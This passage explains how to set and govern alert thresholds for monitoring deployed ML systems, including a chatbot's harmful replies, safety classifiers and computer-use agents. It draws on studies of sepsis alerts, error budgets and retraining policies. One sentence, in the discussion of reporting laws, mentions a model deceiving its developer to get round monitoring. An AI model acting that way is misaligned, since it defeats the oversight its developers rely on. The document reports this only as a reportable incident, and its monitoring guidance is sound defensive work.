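For the chatbot, the gambler could bet that the rate of bad replies is 0.7% rather than 0.5%. The money grows by a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 with every bad reply and shrinks by about 0.2% with every good one. A night with 70 bad replies in 10,000 multiplies the money by about 36, and a night with 50 reduces it to 4% of what it was. If the team raises an alert when the money reaches $1,000, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most one in 1,000. If the true rate is 0.7% from the start, the alert comes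 in two or three nights.

Like the gambler for the hiring software, this one is slow to detect a fault that begins later, because the money shrinks before the fault starts. The team can fix this by topping the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The logarithm of the money then behaves exactly like a CUSUM, whose running total also can't fall below zero. But with the top-ups, false alarms will eventually happen, and the guarantee is only that they will be at least 1,000 nights apart on average.

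Anytime-valid tests are best for questions that have an end, such as whether a canary release is worse than the old version. A CUSUM is usually better for a system that will run for years. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to test whether a system's error rate has risen above a tolerated level. This makes the test more useful than one for any change in the data, but it needs labels or a good substitute for them.

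*CURA* (2026) tested alarms for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Each attempt at a task has a clear end, and the alarm should go off during attempts that are going to fail. With the accepted false alarm rate set at 10%, a betting version of the alarm gave false alarms in 9.7% of successful attempts. It went off earlier than a CUSUM with a fixed threshold but caught fewer failures. In repeated trials on held-out data, the CUSUM gave false alarms in 5.6% of successful attempts but caught only 41% of failures on average.

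All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. A common version, the *conformal test martingale*, ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones, and the gambler bets on a run of unusual cases. The game is fair only if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Chatbot traffic isn't exchangeable, because homework questions arrive on weekdays and relationship problems perhaps late at night. The gambler can win money from such a pattern even when the chatbot is working as well as before.

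Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested such a monitor on five real streams of forecasts, using it to decide when to correct the forecasting model. The guarantee failed, and they traced the failure to the stream of scores rather than the monitor's design. The corrections also cause a problem because they change the scores the monitor receives next. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports low false alarm rates for its monitor of safety classifiers, but it calls the guarantee nominal and relies on runs without any shift, using 50 in one calibration. Even if none of 50 runs had produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

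Han and Qu recommend checking such methods on data where nothing has changed. Any team can run a similar check on any threshold by replaying a few months in which people confirmed that the system was working, keeping the days in their original order, and counting the alerts. If the formula predicted one false alarm a year and the replay produces nine, the threshold is wrong for that traffic.

### Seasonal and learned baselines

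Regular patterns are a common reason for such a mismatch. Suppose the chatbot's rate of bad replies is normally 0.4% on weekdays and 0.6% at weekends. A single baseline would average 0.46%, with an upper limit of 0.66%, and about one weekend night in five would cross that limit even though nothing was wrong. Separate baselines put the limits at 0.59% for weekdays and 0.83% for weekends. This greatly reduces false alarms and also makes weekday monitoring more sensitive. If the weekday rate rose to 0.6%, the separate limit would trigger an alert on more than half of nights, compared with about one in five for the single limit.

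Each extra pattern leaves less data for each baseline. A month contains only eight or nine weekend days, and a pattern that repeats once a year needs several years of records. Many monitoring tools therefore learn the baseline automatically. The simplest use a moving average of recent weeks. Others train a forecasting model on the time of day, day of the week and holidays, then raise an alert when the actual value is far from the forecast.

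A moving average can miss a slow decline, just as a comparison with the previous month can. If the rate of bad replies rises by 0.002 percentage points a day, it goes from 0.5% to 1.23% in a year. But it stays only about 0.03 points above the average of the previous 30 days, and an alert requires a gap of about 0.2 points. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 0.5% would detect the same rise in about a month.

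Old incidents in a learned baseline can also set the alert limit too high. If a fault pushed the rate to 2% on three of the last 30 nights, those nights raise the average to 0.65% and the standard deviation to about 0.46 points. The upper limit becomes about 2.0%, so the same fault could return without an alert. The team should remove confirmed incidents from the baseline, which requires someone to record when each one began and ended.

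NIST advises engineers to change control limits only for a compelling reason, such as a major change in the process, because frequent changes would defeat the purpose of comparing the present with the past. A factory may go years between major changes, but the chatbot gets an update every week. If each update raises the rate by 0.02 points, far too little to notice, and the team resets the baseline each time, the rate will triple in a year without the team noticing.

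A sensible compromise is to let the software learn how the rate varies over the week but not its overall level. It can learn that weekend rates are normally one and a half times weekday rates, while the weekday level stays fixed at 0.4% until a recurring review changes it. Before accepting a higher level, the reviewers should have people read a fresh random sample to find out whether the users, the grader or the chatbot has changed.

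## How thresholds are set from costs, harm and reviewers' time

A control chart shows how unusual a night's results were, not how much harm the replies caused. If an update makes the chatbot's replies 1% longer, a test on a million replies will probably detect the change, but it doesn't justify waking an engineer. The chart wouldn't flag the chatbot's usual ten replies with dangerous medication advice per nightly sample, even though they correspond to about 1,000 such replies a day.

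In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of two bus routes that took 30 and 35 minutes on average in someone's records. A person hurrying home should take the quicker route even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because they have to take one or the other. A team likewise has to either raise an alert or stay silent, and it can compare the consequences of a false alert with those of a missed problem.

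### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

Let *p* be the probability that something is really wrong, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the team raises an alert, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it stays silent, its expected loss is *p* × *M*. The alert is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

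*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the general form of this rule. Following the rule often means acting on something that is probably a false alarm. For example, it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

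Suppose a night-time alert costs $400 in an engineer's time, and a fault in the chatbot's medication advice does $10,000 of harm for each extra day it lasts. A correct alert costs $400 too, so a miss costs a net $9,600. The threshold is

400 / (400 + 9,600) = 4%.

The team should wake the engineer even if there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong.

To use this rule, the team has to convert its nightly count into a probability. Suppose a fault is present on one night in 100 and doubles the average count from 10 to 20. Before anyone sees the count, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, a count of *n* multiplies those odds by 2^*n* × e^(−10). Each additional bad reply therefore doubles the odds:

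| Bad replies in the sample | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 17 | 5.7% |
| 19 | 19% |
| 20 | 32% |

The cost rule gives a threshold of 17, down from 20. False alarms would rise from one night in 290 to one in 37, but the team would detect a doubled rate on the first night 78% of the time instead of 53%. False alarms and missed nights together would cost about $11,700 a year, compared with $17,000 now.

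A team will set the threshold too low if it counts the cost of responding only when an alert is false. The error hardly matters when the response costs $400. But if the response is to take the chatbot offline at a cost of $6,000, the correct threshold is 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%, and the mistaken one is 6,000 / 16,000 = 38%. Elkan criticises a similar mistake in a widely used table of costs for German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money in both cases.

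The cost of a miss should also exclude harm that an alert could not have prevented. If the engineer could prevent only half of the $10,000 in harm, the threshold would double to 8%. Each response therefore needs its own threshold. OpenAI has had to set one for reporting a user to the police, which should require far stronger evidence than asking an employee to read a conversation.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated. If a model divided every patient's risk by ten, someone with a 40% risk of cancer would appear to have a 4% risk and might decline a biopsy.

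### Harms that are hard to price

Few people would accept valuing injuries to users at $10,000 a day. Elkan notes that costs need not be measured in money. Since only the ratio between the costs matters, the team can instead ask how many nights it would accept wasting on false alarms to catch one real fault.

Any threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. With a threshold of 20, the team ignores a count of 19, when the probability of a fault is 19%, so it is treating a missed fault as at most about four times as bad as waking an engineer for nothing. That ratio is hard to defend for advice that could injure someone, and the team might never have noticed it without the calculation.

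A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often good enough. If the harm were ten times as large, $100,000 a day, the threshold would fall only from 17 to 14, although false alarms would then occur about one night in seven. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing options across the range of reasonable ratios. If one grader does better than another whether a miss is 20 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the team can choose it without agreeing on the exact ratio.

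Some people object to any such ratio because it treats injury as something a company may trade for savings, and the users who might be injured haven't agreed to the trade. The objection is strongest when the company chooses the ratio alone and bears little of the harm. But every threshold implies a ratio, and others find it harder to challenge if the company doesn't state it.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

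The same rule applies to individual conversations. Suppose the company now runs a classifier on every conversation, and there are 1,000,000 a day, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- harmful and flagged: 100 × 90% = 90
- harmless but flagged: 999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000.

The classifier flags about 1,090 conversations, and its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is only about 8%. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting false flags to 0.01% of harmless conversations would raise it to 47%.

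The number of flags is also a poor measure of harm. If harmful conversations doubled to 200 a day, the classifier would flag about 1,180 conversations, an increase of only 8%.

OpenAI accepts some false positives when it looks for users in distress, because it would otherwise miss too many of them. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Vickers and colleagues measure this trade-off with *net benefit*, which weights false flags by a rate set by the threshold and subtracts them from correct flags. If a classifier makes 90 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, a threshold of 4% means that one correct flag offsets 24 false ones. The net benefit is then 90 − 1,000/24 ≈ 48, equivalent to catching 48 harmful conversations with no false flags. At 10%, one correct flag offsets only 9 false ones, so the net benefit is 90 − 1,000/9 ≈ −21, and flagging nothing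 would be better.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) expresses net benefit in terms of precision and calibration. A set of flags has a positive net benefit only if its precision is higher than the threshold, which gives reviewers a quick check.

### How many cases people can read

If reading a conversation takes four minutes, one person can read about 100 a day. A company with three readers can't use a threshold that produces 1,090 flags. It can instead rank conversations by the classifier's score and have people read the top 300. An invented set of results shows what it would gain from more readers:

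| Conversations read per day | Harmful ones found | Precision | Precision of the added conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 45% |
| 300 | 70 | 23% | 12.5% |
| 1,090 | 90 | 8% | 2.5% |

If the cost rule makes a conversation worth reading at a 4% chance of harm, the company should pay for the second and third readers but not for eight more. With those eight, overall precision would still be 8%, above the threshold, but only 2.5% of the added conversations would be harmful.

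A threshold based on capacity can hide a growing problem. If harmful conversations double, reviewers still get 300 conversations a day, but the cut-off score rises and more harmful conversations go unread. The team should therefore record the cut-off score every day and keep measuring the prevalence of harmful conversations in a random sample.

The random sample also helps the team check whether the threshold is in the right place. Without it, cases below the threshold, like rejected job applicants, would never get a label. The *Thresholding User Guide*, a manual for alert software, describes spending some rounds labelling whatever case arrives next, regardless of its score. In the guide's example, the chance of doing this in a given round falls from about 45% at the start to 5% after 3,600 rounds, as the threshold becomes more certain.

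### A cheap filter followed by a better one

A company can also reduce false flags by using two classifiers in sequence. Suppose a cheap filter passes on 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, for a total of about 10,100 a day. A slower, more accurate model then flags 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers get about 190 conversations a day, of which 90 are harmful. If the second model costs one cent per conversation, the company pays about $100 a day, compared with $10,000 to run that model on every conversation.

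*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement among AI providers. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they occur, and slower ones analyse the flagged conversations afterwards. Providers also periodically check pooled logs for problems that the fast classifiers miss.

Harmful conversations that the filter discards never reach the second model, so the filter needs a low threshold. The second model will probably do worse in service than in a separate test, because the harmless conversations that get past the filter are the ones that look most like harmful ones. The team should therefore measure the second model's error rates on conversations that the filter has passed.

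### What too many alerts do to people

People who receive too many alerts start to dismiss them, which is called *alert fatigue*. Most of the numbers on this come from hospitals. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug-interaction alerts, with a range of 49% to 96% across health systems. At one academic medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of them were later judged clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

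Clinicians are right to override false alerts, so these override rates don't show how many real dangers they missed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) raises the concern that overriding becomes a habit and that clinicians then dismiss true alerts too.

People seem less likely to accept alerts as the number of alerts grows. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a finding that clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to test two possible mechanisms, which were overload, when people have too much work or can't easily tell useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitisation, when they see the same alert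 too often. A team that suspects overload should cut the total number of alerts, while one that suspects desensitisation should start with the repeats.

Staff may also stop complaining about alerts because they have stopped paying attention to them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some participants reported less fatigue from useless alerts, and one explained that staff didn't rely on them.

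Lowering a threshold can leave a team dealing with fewer faults if false alarms tire its reviewers. Suppose a team detects 80% of faults and acts on 90% of its alerts, so it deals with 72% of faults. If it lowers the threshold to detect 90% of faults, but the extra false alarms lead it to act on only 60% of alerts, it will deal with 54%. The estimated harm of a false alarm should therefore include some of the resulting loss of attention to later alerts.

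### Sepsis alerts since 2021

The newer version of Epic's sepsis model still produces many false alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, about 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The new version did better than the old one on every measure, but with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

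The number of false alerts also depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the model at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran without showing staff its scores. They found six false alerts for every true one when they used only each patient's highest score, and 24 when they assessed predictions hour by hour, as staff would experience them.

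Many hospitals mute repeated alerts. In the simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total, though most of the remaining alerts were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that with eight-hour muting, the chance that the model ranked a random sepsis case above a random non-case fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones, which would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. The model had not been adapted to those hospitals, and an adapted version might do better, but any hospital that mutes alerts should test the muted system as well as the model.

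Another hospital chose its threshold to limit alert fatigue. According to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, an earlier tool there had raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. For its replacement, the team decided in advance to aim for 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. It chose a threshold that met the false positive goal and accepted a sensitivity of 76% so that clinicians would be interrupted less often.

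### Error budgets and burn rates

Software reliability engineers try to save people's attention by waking them only for faults that threaten an agreed target, called a service level objective (SLO). Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains the method. If the SLO is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the other 0.1% may fail, and this allowance is the *error budget*. The *burn rate* is how fast the service uses this budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

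Thirty days contain 720 hours, so a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4/720 = 2% of the budget in an hour. With a much simpler rule that raises an alert whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail in ten minutes, a team could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its target.

The chatbot's team could apply this to a quality metric, such as the share of replies that are garbled, cut off or in the wrong language. Suppose the usual rate is 0.3% and the company allows 0.5%. That is a budget of 150,000 bad replies out of 30 million in 30 days. Google's suggested starting points would give these alerts:

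| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Share of bad replies | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 7.2% | Wake an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 3% | Wake an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.5% | Open a ticket for the next working day |

With these settings, a sudden fault gets attention within hours, and a small lasting one can wait until morning. Google also recommends requiring a high burn rate over a shorter period, a twelfth as long, so that the alert stops soon after someone fixes the fault. A one-hour alert, for example, also checks the past five minutes.

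The method can fail when targets are less demanding. If the company wants its ticket sorter to be right 90% of the time, a burn rate of 14.4 would require an error rate of 144%, so the one-hour alert could never go off. The method also doesn't suit loan defaults, because a lender can't calculate this month's burn rate from labels that arrive next year.

Rare events cause the opposite problem. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target. A single failure uses 13.9% of the 30-day error budget, produces a burn rate of 100 for that hour, and wakes an engineer. If the chatbot's team grades about 400 replies an hour and allows 0.001% of replies to contain weapons instructions, one flagged reply would produce a burn rate of about 250, even if the grader flagged it by mistake.

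Failed requests and harmful replies also differ in ways that changing the settings can't fix. A user can usually repeat a failed request, but nobody can undo an injury caused by a harmful reply. Failed requests are often about equally bad, whereas a single reply that encourages suicide is worse than thousands of rude ones. And because a budget is an average, a system can stay within it even when one group of users gets most of the failures.

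Teams sometimes treat unused error budget as room to take risks, such as releasing new features faster. This is reasonable for garbled replies but indefensible for child sexual abuse material, where no amount is acceptable. Alerts also can't protect a target that allows almost no failures. With a 99.999% target, a complete outage uses a month's budget in 26 seconds, before anyone could respond. Google tries to prevent such outages, for instance by releasing a change to 1% of users first (a canary release), so that a change that fails completely takes 43 minutes to use the budget. For the worst harms, the equivalent is a guardrail that blocks the reply, combined with a canary release.

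### Warning levels, action levels and fixed limits

Many teams give a metric two thresholds. At the *warning level*, someone investigates during working hours. At the *action level*, someone must act at once, or software acts automatically. For the medication advice, the team might set the warning level at 14 bad replies and the action level at 17.

Warnings are useful only if people respond to them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one hospital, compared three levels of alert about inappropriate prescriptions. Staff stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1.0% of those with a reminder (517 of about 52,000). The three groups contained different kinds of problem, so the level of the alert doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a team whose alerts lead to action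 as rarely as these reminders did should remove them or put them in a weekly summary.

For a *zero-tolerance category*, the action level is one confirmed case. The case should be confirmed because a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of a million daily conversations would otherwise start 1,000 false emergencies a day. The company therefore needs enough reviewers to check every flag in the category promptly.

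The law sets some limits. Sidhu and colleagues list the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report can be due before anyone is hurt, for example if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Because a single event can require a report, a company can't average these events into a monthly rate, or leave alerts that might lead to a 24-hour report in a queue over a weekend.

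Contracts can set limits too. If a supplier has promised that its ticket sorter will be right 95% of the time, it should set its own warning level higher, perhaps at 97%, so that it has time to fix a decline before it breaks the contract.

### Who approves a threshold, and when it changes

An engineer who has had three false alarms in a week has a good reason to want a higher threshold, but users would bear the consequences of the extra misses. Google treats lowering a reliability target as a product decision to negotiate with everyone who has a stake in the service. For a harm metric, the product team could propose the threshold, and someone outside the team who understands the harm should approve it. The record should include how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a false alarm, the expected numbers of each, and how many people are available to respond. The engineer on call might be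 allowed to raise a threshold for one night, but only for less serious harms.

Sidhu and colleagues make more detailed proposals in their July 2026 paper. They recommend that organisations:

- define and document how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and record how many occur
- recalibrate thresholds and baselines at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters or large shifts in the data
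- combine automated detection with human review and reports from users
- group, rank and route alerts to limit their number, but never suppress a high-severity alert or a new kind of anomaly.

The paper doesn't suggest numbers for the tolerances. Its proposals come from standards and earlier research, not from a trial, and it lists the balance between sensitivity and alert fatigue as an open problem.

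For the medication alert, the team might tolerate up to one false alarm a month and require at least a 90% chance of detecting a doubled rate within two nights. A threshold of 17 meets both conditions, with about 0.8 false alarms a month and a 95% chance of detection. The old threshold of 20 has a 78% chance of detection, which is below the required 90%.

False negatives are harder to record because a missed fault produces no alert. Teams can find some of them among incidents that people report before a monitor does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A team can check each such report against its metrics to see whether a different threshold would have caught the problem, or whether the team was measuring the wrong thing.

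Monthly recalibration could conflict with NIST's advice to change control limits only for a compelling reason. A team can follow both practices by checking each month whether the threshold still meets the documented tolerances, and changing those tolerances only in a recurring review.

The sepsis study by Wong and colleagues shows why these checks need local data. Although each of the four health systems had adapted the model to its own patients, the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one and 37 at another, on a scale from 0 to 100. A new version of the chatbot's classifier could change its scores just as much, even if it ranks conversations better. Before switching, the team should run both versions on the same labelled conversations and find the new cut-off that meets its tolerances.

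## How an alert leads to a response

After an alert, people have to confirm that something is wrong, limit the harm, find and fix the cause, and check that the fix worked. They usually have to limit the harm before they know the cause.

### One alert at the lender, from arrival to closure

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and approves 60% of them. One supplier provides the income records for 400 of the 1,000 applicants, and on Monday it starts putting monthly income in the field for yearly income. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, the nightly check finds that average recorded income has fallen by 37% and the approval rate has dropped to 45%, and it alerts the engineer on call.

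The engineer first checks whether the monitoring itself is at fault. For example, the nightly job might have read only half of Monday's file. Income and approvals come from different databases, so a fall in both suggests a real problem. The engineer then opens 20 of Monday's applications. In eight of them, the applicant stated an income of around $48,000, but the record shows around $4,000. All eight records came from the same supplier.

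The next step is to give the incident a severity level, which determines how fast people must act. The lender uses four levels:

- Level 1: someone could die or suffer serious or irreversible harm, or a legal reporting deadline may have started. The engineer wakes a senior manager and acts within an hour.
- Level 2: people are getting wrong decisions that the lender can still put right. Someone limits the harm the same day.
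- Level 3: a metric has moved, but nobody appears to have been harmed. The system's owner investigates during working hours.
- Level 4: the alert was false. The engineer records why.

This incident is level 2 because the lender can still give a loan to someone it wrongly refused on Monday. The engineer bases the level on the harm that could plausibly be happening, and can lower the level later. The distance between the metric and its threshold is a poor guide to the level. Companies have to write their own definitions of the levels because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, no standard classification of AI incidents exists. One company's level 1 may therefore be another's level 3.

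Each incident also needs one owner to coordinate the work, who may not be the person doing the repair. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 of the 94 sources report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, almost as many as report difficulty locating a cause. Naveed and colleagues recommend deciding who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts, and who can change its settings or approve a response. Teams that may have to handle an incident together should agree beforehand on who coordinates.

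The engineer now turns to the runbook. A good runbook fits on a page and explains what the check measures, how to confirm the problem, which actions the engineer may take alone, how to undo each one, and whom to call if they don't work. This runbook lets the engineer stop the model from automatically refusing anyone whose record came from a faulty source. Approvals can continue, because an applicant approved on an income recorded far too low would almost certainly be approved on the correct one. Before changing anything, the engineer saves the records, the model version and the current settings, since a hasty fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

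On Tuesday morning the owner learns that the supplier had announced its new format in an email to an employee who has since left. The owner has the supplier correct the feed, and adds a rule that rejects any record showing less than a third of the income the applicant stated. Multiplying the supplier's figures by 12 would be quicker, but if the supplier later went back to yearly figures without warning, every income would be 12 times too high, and the lender would approve people who couldn't afford their loans.

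To check the repair, the team rescores Monday's 400 applicants with their correct incomes. The model approves 240 of them, the usual 60%, compared with 90 before. The lender writes to the 150 people it wrongly refused. On Wednesday, approvals are back to normal, which is good evidence that the repair worked because this metric is usually steady. One normal night would be weaker evidence of a repair to the chatbot's medication advice. Even if the true rate were still 20 replies a night, double the usual ten, the sample would show a near-normal count of 13 or fewer on about one night in 15.

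The incident record shows when the fault began, when the alert went out, when the harm stopped and who made each decision. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template includes an incident's "end date" without defining it, so it could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm ended. The lender should record both dates and mark the faulty records so that nobody trains a model on them when their labels arrive a year later.

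The team considers changing the metric only after that. The fault ran for a whole day because the check runs once a night. An hourly check would take few extra resources and might have cut the wrong refusals to a handful. If the alert had been false, the team would note that too, but one false alarm is not a good reason to raise a threshold.

### First actions for common signals

A team can decide most first actions in advance. For the lender, the hiring company and the chatbot, the decisions might look like this:

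| Signal | First action | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken input data | Hold automatic refusals that depend on the data, and block retraining | Engineer on call | 4 hours |
| Drift without loss of accuracy | Look for the cause and label a fresh sample, but leave the model alone | The system's owner | 5 working days |
| Fall in accuracy | Check the labels and input data, then send doubtful cases to staff | The system's owner and the manager who relies on the outputs | 1 working day |
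| Disparity between groups | Recheck the counts, and have staff reread recent rejections from the affected group | Someone outside the product team, with legal advice | 1 working day |
| Rise in harmful replies | Read the flagged replies, then roll back if the rise followed an update, or filter if it didn't | Engineer on call, or a senior manager for a shutdown | 1 hour |

No study has tested time limits like these. They reflect how quickly harm builds up and whether anyone can undo it. A lender's accuracy figures are already months old, for example, so one more day makes little difference.

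Disparities between groups are the easiest signal to mishandle. US law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex, so a manager there cannot close the gap at once by lowering the pass mark for the affected group. In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, the remedies practitioners listed for bias were rebalanced data, more diverse data and changes to how the model learns. These may improve the next version, but they don't help applicants the software has already rejected, who need someone to reread their applications.

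### When a response does damage

A *filter* is quick to add and easy to remove. Suppose the chatbot's team blocks replies that look like dangerous medication advice, and the filter catches 90% of the 1,000 dangerous replies a day but also blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then stops 900 dangerous replies and about 1,000 harmless ones, perhaps including instructions for someone who has just taken too many tablets. A filter can also hide the fault in the model, because the prevalence of harmful replies falls even though the model produces them as often as before. The team should therefore keep counting harmful replies both before and after the filter.

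*Human review of every case* requires enough reviewers. At ten minutes each, the 400 applicants with faulty income records would take about nine people a full day. Three reviewers working for one day could spend just over three minutes on each applicant. Hurried reviewers who can see the model's recommendation may simply accept it. Hiding the recommendation until reviewers have decided makes the review slower but more useful.

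A *restriction of use* means no longer using the system for cases it handles badly. When the chatbot's Spanish instructions lacked the paragraph on medication, the company could have blocked only medication questions in Spanish. Switching off Spanish altogether would have affected a tenth of the chatbot's traffic, and almost all of those replies were harmless. Any restriction that affects one group of users may need the same legal advice as the original disparity.

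*Rollback* is usually the best first response when a fault begins with an update, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. It doesn't fix a fault that comes from outside the model, since the lender's previous model would have received the same wrong incomes. Rollback also brings back any problems the update had fixed. If the update closed a security hole, the engineer may have to choose between two dangerous versions.

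*Shutdown* stops all outputs, both harmful and useful. It is the right choice for the hiring software if recruiters can take over, because a late answer harms applicants less than a wrong one. It is riskier in a hospital where nurses rely on a model's warnings and no longer make the checks it replaced.

*Retraining* is the slowest of these responses and can do the most lasting damage, because it can build a temporary fault into the model. Suppose nobody had investigated the lender's alert. Three months later, a program automatically retrains the model on the first 45 days of affected loans, using missed first payments as labels. About 4,000 of those borrowers have monthly income recorded as yearly income, and 2% of them missed the payment. Another 100 really do earn less than $10,000 a year, and 20% of them missed it. The program can't tell the two kinds of borrower apart, so it finds that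 people with a recorded income below $10,000 miss their first payment

(80 + 20) / 4,100 = 2.4%

of the time. The retrained model will look like an improvement. Approvals return to normal, and the drift alert stops because the faulty records are now part of the baseline. Even a canary release would favor the new model, which really is better than the old one on faulty records. The damage appears when the supplier corrects its feed, and the lender starts treating people with very low incomes as a 2.4% risk instead of a 20% risk.

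### An experiment with retraining, alerts and rollback

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a set of rules meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Their program retrains a model only if three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised a flag.
2. At least 70% of the planned training cases, all from after the drift began, have labels.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.

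If the detector raises a flag but either of the other conditions fails, the program sends an alert and keeps the current model.

A retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary release. It receives 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until 600 have labels. The program rolls back if the new model is more than three percentage points less accurate than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the input data look corrupted. The new model permanently replaces the old one only if there is also at least modest evidence that it is better.

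After a rollback caused by corrupted data, the program blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row look clean or a time limit runs out. If the rollback happened because the new model performed poorly, the wait is shorter, and a severe drop in accuracy can end it early.

The study scores each policy with the formula

net utility = correct predictions − *C*r × retrains − *C*a × alerts − *C*b × rollbacks.

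A policy's score is its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retrains, alerts and rollbacks. Each penalty is expressed as an equivalent number of wrong predictions. The penalty for a retrain is *C*r, and by default the penalty is 5% of *C*r for an alert and 20% for a rollback. If *C*r is 100, a policy with 8,500 correct predictions, three retrains, four alerts and one rollback scores 8,500 − 300 − 20 − 20 = 8,160.

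Sadeghian and colleagues tested their program on 13 data streams. Eight were real public datasets on subjects such as electricity prices and flight delays, and the other five were real data with artificial faults added. They compared the program with six baselines: never responding, retraining at fixed intervals, retraining whenever the detector raised a flag, sending alerts only, retraining on a flag with a canary release, and retraining on a flag only if the expected gain exceeded the cost.

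When a retrain counted as much as one wrong prediction, retraining at fixed intervals or on every flag scored highest on every stream, with one tie. When a retrain counted for more, their program beat three common policies at once (never responding, retraining at fixed intervals and retraining on every flag) on four streams, but only within a limited range for each. Depending on the stream, the range started at 41 to 237 wrong predictions per retrain and ended at 961 to 1,984. Below that range, it was better to retrain more freely, and above it, to do nothing. The four streams came from only two datasets, and three of them contained artificial faults.

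Removing the canary release raised utility on 11 of the 13 streams when each retrain was penalized as much as one wrong prediction. It also removed rollback, because the program can roll back only during a canary release. The canary may have been blocking better models. Adding the same canary to the policy that retrained on every flag lowered that policy's score on 11 streams, because the canary rejected many new models that would have done better than the old ones.

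That isn't a good reason for the chatbot's team to give up canary releases. The formula weights every error equally, so a reply that injures someone would count no more than a misjudged flight delay. The streams were also tabular data rather than text, and the canary release was simulated. The result does show that a canary release has a downside, and that a team with cheap retraining and mild errors may do better without one.

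The corruption tests are the most relevant to the lender. The program's data check caught 99.9% of crude corruption but only 0.5% of a subtler kind that the researchers had designed to evade it. On the stream with subtle corruption, rollbacks occurred after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, as intended. Even so, the program made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions, out of roughly 540,000, than the policy that retrained on every flag and had no protection.

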